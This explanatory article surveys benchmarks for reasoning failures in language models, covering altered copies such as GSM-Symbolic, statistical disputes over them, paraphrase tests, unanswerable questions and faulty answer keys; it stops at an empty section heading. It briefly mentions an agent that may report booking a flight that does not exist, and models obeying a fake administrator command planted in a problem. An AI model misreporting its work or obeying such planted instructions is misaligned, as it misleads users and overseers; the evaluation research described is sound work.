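# Benchmarks for reasoning failures in large language models, and how well they predict reliability in real use

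## What counts as a reasoning failure, and what a benchmark reports

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, producing an answer to a question piece by piece. People use these models to write software, read medical notes and look up rules and facts, and the models sometimes reason badly. Researchers measure how often this happens with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is usually a single number. If a model fails 3% of the items in a reasoning benchmark, how often will it fail at the task a particular clinic, software team or office wants it to do?

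NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two readings of a benchmark score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact items in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the wider population of similar questions. If a model tries 200 items once each and gets six wrong, it failed 3% of those items. Saying that it fails 3% of all similar questions is an estimate, and applying that figure to a clinic's questions takes a further inference, because the items did not come from that clinic's work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the way pre-release test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

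### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of text, adjusting the connections whenever its output is wrong. They then refine it on narrower material and on feedback about good and bad answers. In use, the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

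The model picks each token at random, weighted by probability, which is the main reason the same prompt can give different answers. If the network assigns 70% to "Tuesday" and 30% to "Wednesday", about three runs in ten will produce "Wednesday". Some systems let the user set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token, but even then the answers can differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A provider's server handles many people's requests in batches, and the batch size, which varies with traffic, affects the order in which the chips add. The probabilities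 therefore shift slightly even though the user has changed nothing, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, this may change which one is picked.

A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without this training answers "sugar cube" and then justifies that answer clue by clue. The reasoning model tests a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chooses the coffee beans. Writing out the steps gives the model a chance to drop a bad idea, but it takes more computing time and can produce irrelevant or repetitive stretches. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025),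 rounding differences in a reasoning model's early tokens can also cascade into a different chain and a different answer.

### A definition and two axes

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey of the research (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), defines a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from the expected coherence, relevance or factual correctness. Taken literally, this definition is broad enough to include a wrong birth date, which involves memory and hardly any reasoning. The survey itself puts invented facts ("hallucinations") in an appendix on other kinds of failure. For counting reasoning failures, it works better to define them more narrowly, as wrong, incoherent or unstable answers to questions whose solutions follow from the information given or from common knowledge. An answer is unstable if it changes from one attempt to the next, or when the question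 is reworded but means the same thing.

Song and colleagues sort failures along two axes, one of which is the type of reasoning. Informal reasoning is everyday judgement, including guesses about what other people think and feel. Formal reasoning follows explicit rules, as in logic, arithmetic and code. Embodied reasoning concerns space, objects and forces. It matters most for robots, but text-only models also encounter problems that require it. For example, when asked whether a light bulb inside a house is bigger than the house, models correctly answered "no", but they wrongly gave the same answer when the question put the house inside the bulb.

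The other axis is the type of failure, and here an example of each helps.

A fundamental failure comes from how models are designed or trained and appears across many tasks. Miscounting is an example. When asked how many times "a" occurs in the sequence a a b b a c c d a, a model answered 3 instead of 4. One explanation is that the network receives tokens, which don't always correspond to single letters.

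A limitation is a reasoning failure specific to one domain, such as social reasoning. In one test, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and cannot know that they are mouldy. Models correctly answered that she was unaware of the mould, but then often predicted that she would report it instead of paying for the crisps.

A lack of robustness shows when a model does well on an item and then stumbles over a trivial change. Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years; how old is Jessica now? The answer is 24. Researchers added a sentence saying that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica, which has no bearing on the question, and a model that had solved the original got the new version wrong. An item of this sort is an altered copy: a known item with its names, numbers, wording or premises changed, so that one can compare the answers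 to the two versions. (The added sentence makes the father 12 at the time and 14 when Claire was born. Whoever alters an item has to check what the alteration implies.)

Many of these examples come from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They illustrate each type of failure but don't show how often current models fail in that way. The types also overlap. The survey lists cognitive biases, such as giving too much weight to the first number mentioned, under both fundamental failures and lack of robustness. Calling a failure "fundamental" is also a claim about its cause, but a benchmark records only outputs, and researchers disagree about how to classify individual errors.

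### Where reasoning shades into missing knowledge

The definition above leans on the phrase "information given or common knowledge", and that is its weak spot. Take the reversal curse. A model could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Song and colleagues class this as a fundamental failure of logic, since anyone who has the first fact can infer the second. (The inference has to be a real one: *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that merely swapping the two halves of a statement does not always give a valid reversal. A robin is a bird, but a bird need not be a robin.)

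Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, treat the same failure as one of recall. They tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the crucial name or date and had it supply the rest. To see whether the model knew the fact, they asked four questions without that text, two direct and two reversed, and required success on all four. The leading models had stored nearly all the facts but could not recall a quarter to a third of them when answering without intermediate steps. The models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but not when they could pick the answer from a list. Writing out intermediate steps helped them recall many of the facts they had otherwise failed to recall.

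*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) offers contrary evidence. It examines training methods that cure the reversal curse and reports signs that the cured models store the forward and reverse facts as two separate entries. If so, a model without such training may lack the second entry, and its error would look much more like missing knowledge.

A wrong answer can look like bad logic, poor recall or a gap in what the model has learned. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) places retrieval and reasoning on a continuum, according to how much a model must transform what it retrieves, and holds that most tasks need both. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, recommends that when a benchmark needs world knowledge but isn't meant to measure it, developers test that knowledge directly first and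 adjust the scores. The distinction matters to users because supplying the relevant document may fix a gap in knowledge, but it will not help a model that already has the document and draws the wrong conclusion from it.

Whether an error is a reasoning failure can be doubtful even when the model had all the facts it needed. *MemFail* (2026), a benchmark for systems that store notes for a model to use later, counts an error as a reasoning failure when the system stored and retrieved the right note but the model did not use it properly. In one item, Marek gives his carved coin only to people who have been his friends for at least seven years. A user who has known Marek for eight years asks whether he will hand it over. The model replied "Probably — but not guaranteed", which was marked as a reasoning failure because the reference answer was yes. But "only" means that seven years of friendship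 is necessary, not that it is enough. According to one of the retrieved notes, Marek is also just "usually" ready to give the coin after seven years. The model's answer therefore seems better than the reference answer. Researchers call this a label error, which means either that the reference answer is wrong or that the item is too ambiguous or contradictory to have one right answer.

### What the score counts

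A failure in a benchmark is an attempt that the scoring rule marks wrong. For school arithmetic, the rule may require an exact match with the reference answer, so a correct sum in the wrong format can fail. For longer answers, researchers often use a judge model, which is a language model that scores or classifies another model's output. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor, and its score depends on the final result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may report that it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic also describes a case in which its own model, Claude Opus 4.5, found a loophole in an airline's booking policy. The solution was better for the customer, but the benchmark scored it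 as a failure.

The failure rate is the share of attempts that the rule marks wrong. It means little unless it is reported with the set of items, the model, its settings and tools, and the number of attempts. Because answers vary between attempts, researchers use three measures of success. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at an item succeeds, averaged over the items. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

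Imagine a benchmark of four items and two models, each with a pass@1 of 75%. The first model has a 75% chance on every item. Over three independent attempts, its pass@3 is about 98% and its pass^3 about 42% (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The second model always solves three of the items and never solves the fourth, so all its measures stand at 75%. The averages are equal, but someone who repeats the work every day would find the two models very different. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, accordingly reads pass@3 as a sign of capability and pass^3 as a sign of reliability. Reliability here is how consistently a model gives correct output on a kind of task, across repeated attempts and small changes of wording; pass^k captures the repeated attempts, and altered copies test the wording. (How to estimate these measures from a few attempts, and with what confidence interval, is a statistical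 problem of its own.)

The 3% in the opening question has the same two possible meanings. If each question has an independent 3% chance of failure, a person who asks twenty a day will see at least one failure on 46% of days. If the model always fails the same 3% of items, such as those with calendar dates, a user who draws up rosters may see these failures constantly, while one who never deals with dates will see none of them.

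### Validity, ranking and rate

Whether a score supports a conclusion is a question of validity, a term from psychological testing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. It is hard to establish because, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, nobody can measure an ability such as mathematical reasoning directly, as one measures height. One can check whether several tests of the ability agree with each other, and whether they agree less with tests of something else. Contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data, undermines construct validity because a model may repeat a solution it has seen. Items can also mislead in less obvious ways. Bean and colleagues note that exams taken without calculators use convenient numbers, so a good score on one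 would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores predict an outcome outside the test, such as errors in a clinic's notes or faults in finished software. (Usage varies, and Bean and colleagues discuss this under "predictive" and "ecological" validity.) A benchmark may measure logic well but be a poor predictor of performance in office work, where errors often come from vague requests.

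Criterion validity covers both how well a benchmark predicts the ranking of models in real use and how well it predicts their failure rates, which people easily confuse. If three models fail 3%, 6% and 12% of a benchmark's items but fail 15%, 20% and 40% of the time in real use, the benchmark ranks them correctly but understates each failure rate by a factor of more than three. The ranking is enough for a buyer choosing among the three, but a hospital deciding whether a nurse should check each output needs the failure rate, which the ranking doesn't provide. Once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for it to separate them, it can't rank them either.

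A model's rate is harder to generalize than its ranking. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) sets out the conditions for applying a score beyond the test. For a score to apply to new questions of the same kind, the test items must be independent of the model, randomly sampled from that kind, and numerous enough. For it to apply to related tasks, performance must also stay stable when the source of the questions changes. If every model does worse by about the same amount on the new questions or tasks, the ranking still holds even though the rate is wrong. This happened with ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures and kept their ranking. Whether language models behave the same way needs to be tested separately for each kind of use.

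Suites of reasoning benchmarks differ in what they vary and what they score, so a failure carries a different meaning in each.

| Kind of suite | What a failure there means |
|---|---|
| Altered copies | The model solves the familiar version of a problem but not a changed one, so its success depended on details of that version. |
| Easy questions | The model misses something that most people get right without effort, provided that the answer key is correct. |
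| Graded puzzles | The model has reached a size or depth at which it no longer solves a puzzle whose smaller versions it can solve. |
| Step checks | A written step does not follow from what came before, even if the final answer happens to be right. |
| Agent tasks | The end state is wrong after many steps; the cause may be the model's reasoning, a tool or the software around the model. |

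## Testing with altered copies of known problems

A model that solves a problem may have worked out the answer or reproduced a solution from its training data, and altered copies of the problem help researchers tell which. Researchers can change a detail that doesn't affect the correct answer, such as a person's name, or one that does, such as a price, in which case they work out the new answer beforehand.

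Much of this work starts from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school maths problems that need only the four basic operations. In one problem, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She has also bought a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total number of toys to 62. The task is to find how many balls were in the tube. The other toys add up to 48, so the answer is 14. The table illustrates six ways to alter this problem.

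| Change | What the altered copy contains | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Maya and her cousin replace Sophie and her nephew | 14 |
| Numbers | 47 blocks, 26 animals, 38 rings and 235 toys in all | 124 |
| Wording | "Sophie has 62 toys now that she has bought a tube of bouncy balls" | 14 |
| Irrelevant clause | Five of the blocks are slightly smaller than the rest | 14 |
| Missing fact | The total is left out | Nobody can tell without the total |
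| False premise | The purchase brings the total to 40 | Impossible, since she already had 48 |

A missing fact or a false premise leaves a problem with no answer, so the correct response is to point out what is wrong instead of giving a number. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition that uses harder maths problems, also introduces typing errors and puts the same mathematics in a different setting.

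### How GSM-Symbolic makes its copies

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple built the best-known suite of altered copies, *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned each of 100 items from GSM8K's test set into a template by replacing the names and numbers with blanks and adding rules for filling them.

Mirzadeh and colleagues included the template for Sophie's toys in the conference version, published in 2025. The software draws each of the three quantities between 5 and 100, the total between 100 and 500, and the answer between 85 and 200. It keeps only draws in which the quantities and the answer add up to the total. The new numbers in the table above are one permitted draw. The worked solution has the same blanks, which the software fills in to give 47 + 26 + 38 = 111 and 235 − 111 = 124.

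The researchers made 50 copies from each template, 5,000 in total, and grouped them into 50 sets, each with one copy of every original problem. They reviewed ten copies per template by hand and rechecked any item that fewer than two models had solved. They tested 25 models. Most were small open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and four came from OpenAI. Each prompt included eight worked examples and asked the model to think step by step.

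The table gives the percentage of items that some of these models solved.

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Scores also varied between the 50 sets. The gap between the best and the worst set was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9b and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names caused less variation than changing the numbers. Making the items longer also lowered most models' scores. Gemma2-9b-it solved 84.4% of items after the researchers removed a clause and 41.8% after they added two, while o1-preview scored between 92% and 96% at every length.

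Irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy far more. In one item Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Putting eight solved versions of the same problem, without the clause, into the prompt did not help the models in the main comparison, though some weaker models did much better with them. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models of the time did not reason formally. In their view the models matched each problem to solution steps from their training data, where almost every number in a problem has a use.

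### Sampling variation and harder sums

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a post for the ICLR machine-learning conference by Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov, disputed Mirzadeh and colleagues' statistics. If a model has a 79% chance of answering each item correctly, its scores on sets of 100 items will have a standard deviation of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4 points. The scores of Gemma2-9b-it had a standard deviation of 3 points. Chance alone would therefore produce at least as much spread as Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered remarkable.

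The drop from originals to copies has a similar problem, because 100 originals are a small sample. Gemma2-9b-it's 87% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 79% to 92%, a range that barely includes its 79.1% on the copies. Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately and found that three did significantly worse on the copies and one did significantly better. Two of those four results look doubtful. The published scores on the copies are identical for Gemma-7b and its instruction-trained version (25.6%), and for Llama3-8b and its instruction-trained version (74.6%), although the versions differ by 17 and 13 points respectively on the originals. Someone may have copied figures from one row to the next. Ivanova and colleagues did find weak evidence of a general drop when they analyzed seven models from different families together.

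In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models. Their analysis accounts for some templates being harder than others, which makes it better at detecting small differences. Eight models, not including Gemma-7b, showed a significant difference.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper, accepting that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions but rejecting those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem will solve it whatever names it uses, so a model that solves the original should solve every renamed copy, which Gemma2-9b did not do. This argument concerns consistency on individual problems, whereas the critics tested average scores, and a model can keep the same average while getting different problems right each time.

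A measure of consistency also needs a baseline. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of GSM8K items in which only the names change, or in which "60%" becomes "60 percent", and counts a "flip" when a model solves the original but fails the copy. A model that solves each wording independently with a probability of 90% will flip on 9% of pairs (0.9 × 0.1) even if the changes have no effect. On another 9%, it will fail the original and solve the copy. The changes have therefore hurt performance only if flips outnumber these reverse cases. Flips still matter to users even when the changes do no harm, because the model may solve a problem one day and fail a nearly identical one the next.

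The copies also contain harder sums. The template for Sophie's problem can't reproduce the original, because the smallest total it allows is 100 and the original total is 62. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models add correctly as the numbers grow. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, and 86.6% of the time with ranges closer to the original. The 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points that the model lost on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama3-8b-instruct, which lost nothing on GSM-Symbolic, the estimated difference was under one point. This is only one template, but Długosz and colleagues found that the copies had larger numbers across the whole suite. Once they allowed for the size of the numbers, the difference between originals and copies was no longer significant for four of their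 eight models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote out in its answers and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered copies. On a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, but the model's accuracy fell by eight. Długosz and colleagues likewise found that the size of the numbers had little effect on Gemma-2-9b, and the only explanation they could offer for its drop was that it repeated patterns from its training data.

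If arithmetic errors fully explained the drop in accuracy on altered problems, the drop should shrink when a model writes a short program and lets the computer do the arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues report that the drop disappeared for the small model phi-2 when it answered in code. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports the opposite for a model that already did arithmetic reliably. Writing code was the least robust of the methods compared on GSM-Symbolic, because running the code does not correct a problem that the model has set up wrongly. The same drop can evidently have different causes in different models, so its size alone does not show whether language models reason.

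### Is the added clause really irrelevant?

Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse on items with irrelevant clauses, and neither chance nor arithmetic can explain the losses. The dispute is over whether the added clauses are always irrelevant. One item mentions that some kiwis are small, and most readers would agree that those still count as kiwis. But another published item asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The reference answer, $60, ignores the donation. Both o1 models left out the donated goods and answered $39. A careful person might do the same, assuming that the donation was mentioned because it mattered.

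*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this objection. Apple never released the items with irrelevant clauses, so this replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones, which gave 945 usable items. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 items passed. On the full set, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by almost the same amount as in the original study. On the 117 items that passed, they fell by 0 to 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

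This is good evidence that unclear items inflated the original result, and that models of early 2026 cope well with plainly irrelevant clauses. It doesn't establish that misunderstanding explains the whole effect. GPT-5.5 also rejected clauses such as "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which someone working out today's bill can safely ignore. Since a language model decided which clauses were harmless, it may have removed those that mislead language models. Claude Opus passed 36% of the same clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, though the drop was still negligible on its selection. With only 117 items, the test could also miss a real loss of two or three points. Having a panel of people judge the clauses would settle more than using a second model.

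Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt the irrelevant-clause items with human checking and studied the internals of an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They copied internal states from one version of a problem to another and observed how the answer changed. By their account, the model first strips away the story, then plans which operations to perform, inserts the numbers, and calculates. The misleading clause causes errors at the planning stage, where a small group of components uses it. Some of these components push the model towards the wrong plan, and others push against it. When Qu and Gomes strengthened those pushing against it, the model correctly answered about half of the items it had failed. In those cases, the network was already computing something that favoured the intended answer. This is evidence against the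 idea that the model reads the clause as a sensible person would, but only for this model, which is older than the two Claude models in the replication.

### Contamination and twin sets

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one reason most models did better on the original problems. GSM8K is public and popular, so its items may well have ended up in training data. Fodor (2025) explains in *Line Goes Up?* that this can raise a score in two ways. A model may memorize the answers, or it may learn the benchmark's regularities from similar examples and do better on it without getting better at reasoning in general.

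Altered copies are better at detecting memorized answers than learned solution patterns. All 50 copies of Sophie's problem can be solved by adding three numbers and subtracting the sum from the total. A model that has learned this method from a leaked problem can use it on every copy, so the difference in scores between originals and copies may understate the effect of contamination.

To make a twin set, people write entirely new items that match the old benchmark in style and difficulty, and keep them private so that no model can train on them. If a model scores 90% on the old set and 84% on the twin, the six-point gap is an estimate of how much exposure to the old set raised the model's score. GSM1k, which Hugh Zhang and colleagues built in 2024, is a twin of GSM8K. Mirzadeh and colleagues complain that other researchers could not use GSM1k because it was private.

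The estimate depends on how well the two sets match. If the new items are slightly harder, they will lower a model's score even if it has never seen either set, just as the larger numbers did in GSM-Symbolic. Researchers can check for this by giving both sets to people, or to models trained before the old benchmark appeared. On SciEval, a science benchmark that generates some of its questions afresh, GPT-4 answered 65% of the public physics questions correctly but only 26% of the new ones. Fodor cites this as a sign of how widespread contamination is, but the drop is so large that the generated questions may also have been harder.

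### Reworded questions

Unlike new numbers or added clauses, a paraphrase should not change what an item involves. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of paraphrasing on about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, reading comprehension, common sense, and school and university subjects. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and 34 models answered all the versions. The answer options and their order stayed the same.

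On average, a model gave the same answer to all six wordings of a question in 70% to 85% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Scores also fell. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on typical mixtures of paraphrases, five scored about the same and one scored lower. Average accuracy across all the models was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the paraphrases, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same questions.

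The ranking of the models hardly changed. Lunardi and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so more than 95% of pairs kept their order, ignoring ties. Models also kept their ranking on ImageNet's rebuilt test set, although their accuracy changed.

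This result gives a buyer only limited reassurance. The 34 models ranged from 24% correct, about what guessing would give, to 87%, so almost any set of paraphrases would rank the best above the worst. The top five, which a buyer would be choosing among, scored within four points of each other, and their order could change even with a tau of 0.9.

A consistent model is not necessarily a good one either. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, but among smaller models the less accurate ones were more consistent. Several of the weakest models scored almost the same as each other on every benchmark, as they would if they always picked the same option regardless of the question, which would also make them perfectly consistent.

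Two features of the study limit how far its figures apply today. The models had to reply with a single digit, without writing out any steps. Lunardi and colleagues also tested their paraphrases only indirectly, by comparing scores on the first and the fifth, and still planned to have people check them. If GPT-4o mini tended to lose a detail whenever it reworded a question, both versions would suffer equally, and the comparison would not reveal the problem.

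*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tests models on open-ended problems instead. It turns the same 100 problems used in GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 altered copies, most of them graded by how severe the change is. Language models checked that the paraphrases kept their meaning. For each kind of change, Golsefid looks for a model's "collapse point", the mildest level at which it falls below 80% of its normal score. A model that normally solves 95% of the problems would reach this point when it solves fewer than 76%.

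The four models were o4-mini, which is a reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open model Phi-4-mini. The stronger models coped well with paraphrases, misspellings and odd formatting. Extra context made GPT-4o mini's performance collapse but not Gemini 2.5 Flash's, though the two models otherwise look similar. The performance of all four collapsed when the problem came with contradictory instructions, which ranged from a mild hint at the wrong operation to a fake command from an administrator. Whether that counts as a reasoning failure is debatable, because a model may understand a problem and still obey an instruction to disregard it.

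More unusual alterations still greatly reduce the accuracy of some of the strongest models. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 transformations to problems from the AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. According to Golsefid, these transformations include ciphers and reversed text. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, and by 47% and 53% for two open reasoning models. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 lost almost no accuracy when irrelevant clauses were added in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*. Robustness to one kind of change is therefore a poor guide to robustness to another. Few customers write to a help desk in cipher, so these drops may not predict reliability in real use.

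### Missing facts and false premises

Unanswerable questions have been used in benchmarks since at least 2018, when SQuAD 2.0 added them to a reading comprehension test. FalseQA, from 2023, focuses on questions with false premises. Golsefid's study combines such questions with the ordinary alterations, so readers can compare how the same models behave on the same problems with and without an answer.

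It makes problems unanswerable in five ways: by leaving out an essential fact, citing fabricated evidence, asking for a value that nobody can know yet, inventing an entity, or including an impossible premise. A judge model scores each reply: 1 if the reply rejects the question or asks for the missing quantity, 0.75 if it expresses uncertainty without doing either, 0.25 if it talks around the problem without committing to an answer, and 0 if it answers confidently.

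The models reliably noticed missing facts and fabricated evidence. With impossible premises all four did badly, including the strongest, and calculated an answer as if nothing were wrong. Sophie's toys suggest why the two should differ. Without the total, the calculation can't go ahead. With a total of 40, it goes ahead smoothly and produces 40 − 48 = −8, and a model has to stop and ask what a negative number of balls could mean. (That is a conjecture. The study records replies and does not look inside the models.)

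Four models, only one of them a reasoning model, are too few to show whether reasoning models are better or worse at noticing conflicting premises. A long chain of steps could give a model more chances to notice the conflict, but a model trained with rewards for reaching an answer may also try harder to find one. The poor result from o4-mini does show that writing out steps doesn't prevent the failure by itself.

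The scores also depend on which errors are treated as false premises and which as typos. If someone writes that a shop sold 48 of its 40 cakes, the most helpful reply may be to point out the error and give the answer for the most likely correction. That reply would earn credit on Golsefid's scale, because it identifies the impossible premise, but not under a rule that accepted only refusals.

### From a drop to a failure rate in use

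In real use, people leave out information, add irrelevant details and make mistakes in their questions, so a model's score on one fixed wording probably overstates its reliability. The size of the overstatement depends on how often each kind of change occurs in real questions, which tests with altered copies do not measure.

Suppose a model fails 2% of plain questions and 10% of questions that contain a misleading detail. If one message in twenty contains such a detail, the failure rate in use is 2.4% (0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10%). If half of the messages do, it is 6%, although the accuracy gap between the two kinds of question is still eight points. A benchmark in which every question contains a misleading detail measures the failure rate only for such questions, and the more misleading the details are, the less that rate reflects ordinary use. It is still useful to people whose material is full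 of irrelevant figures, as invoices and case files often are.

The scoring rule can also fail a reply that would be useful to a user. Like the original study, the replication of GSM-Symbolic takes the last number in a reply as the model's answer. If a model told Oliver that there are 190 kiwis, or 185 without the small ones, he would have what he needed, but the benchmark would count a failure because 185 comes last.

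## Testing with easy questions and corrected answer keys

When a model scores 95% on an old and easy benchmark, the remaining 5% may be its own errors or errors in the answer key. Developers have usually blamed the key and moved on to a harder test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a life cycle. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the best score rose from about 34% in 2021 to 96.8% by early 2025, and some developers stopped reporting it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists two harder successors, MMLU-Pro and MATH-500, as "legacy" in its methods guide, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Because developers stop using each benchmark before any model reaches 100%, they have little reason to find out what caused the last few failures, even though users who want a model to do simple work unsupervised need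 to know.

### Cleaning fifteen benchmarks

Vendrow and colleagues took 3,662 items from fifteen benchmarks, mostly in random samples. They gave each item to several leading models and inspected by hand every item that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed faulty questions. They call the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks, meaning a perfect score should be attainable.

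They found four kinds of fault:

- **A wrong reference answer.** Someone has 14 bags with an equal number of cookies in each, and 28 cookies and 86 candies in total. How many bags of cookies are there? The key said 2, but the question states that there are 14.
- **A contradiction.** Ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a buyer then divides 40 new cows among "the twenty stalls".
- **An ambiguity.** One question is whether a baby in a photograph has socks on, and the picture doesn't settle it.
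- **A missing part.** A maths problem concerns a curve "given parametrically by the equations", and no equations follow.

The table shows the number of items removed or corrected. The last column gives the share of the models' original errors that disappeared after these changes.

| Benchmark | Task | Items | Removed | Corrected | Errors due to faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp | One-step arithmetic | 159 | 9 | 0 | 90% |
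| SingleEq | One-equation problems | 109 | 9 | 0 | 93% |
| MultiArith | Arithmetic in several steps | 174 | 3 | 3 | 89% |
| SVAMP | School word problems | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| MMLU | Secondary-school maths | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| Logical Deduction | Putting objects in order | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Object Counting | Counting listed objects | 200 | 9 | 0 | 24% |
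| Navigate | Following directions | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| TabFact | Checking claims against a table | 200 | 27 | 3 | 75% |
| HotpotQA | Reading comprehension | 250 | 66 | 6 | 91% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension | 250 | 86 | 4 | 82% |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 250 | 41 | 6 | 77% |
| Winograd | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |
| VQA v2.0 | Yes/no questions about pictures | 600 | 352 | All relabelled | Not compared |

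The figure for VQA v2.0 overstates how many of its items were faulty, because the benchmark's pictures come in pairs and the researchers dropped both if either was ambiguous.

For GSM8K, the paper's text gives an error rate of 5%, but its own counts show 27 faulty items in 300, or 9%. The counts are the better figure to use because they are consistent with the rest of the paper, since removing 26 items from 300 leaves the 274 on which the researchers then tested models. Even 9% is a minimum, because nobody inspected an item if every model agreed with its answer key, even when the key was wrong.

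Models evidently often give the expected answer to a faulty question, which is how a score of 96.8% is possible with a fault rate of 9%. The 24 models missed an average of 10.1 of the 300 original items and 5.2 of the 274 clean ones, so the 27 faulty items accounted for only about five errors per model. A model may guess what the question's writer meant, as a pupil would, or it may have seen the answer in its training data, but the counts are not enough to tell which.

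About half of the failures on GSM8K were therefore the models' own errors, compared with less than a quarter on SVAMP and nine-tenths on Winograd. The habit of blaming the answer key was right for some benchmarks and badly wrong for others, and nobody could have known which without reading the items.

People who check answer keys can also make mistakes. Another team had 14 experts correct part of MMLU, and 100 of the items they reviewed were also in Vendrow and colleagues' sample. The two teams' answers differed on one of those 100 items, where an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

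### The failures that remained

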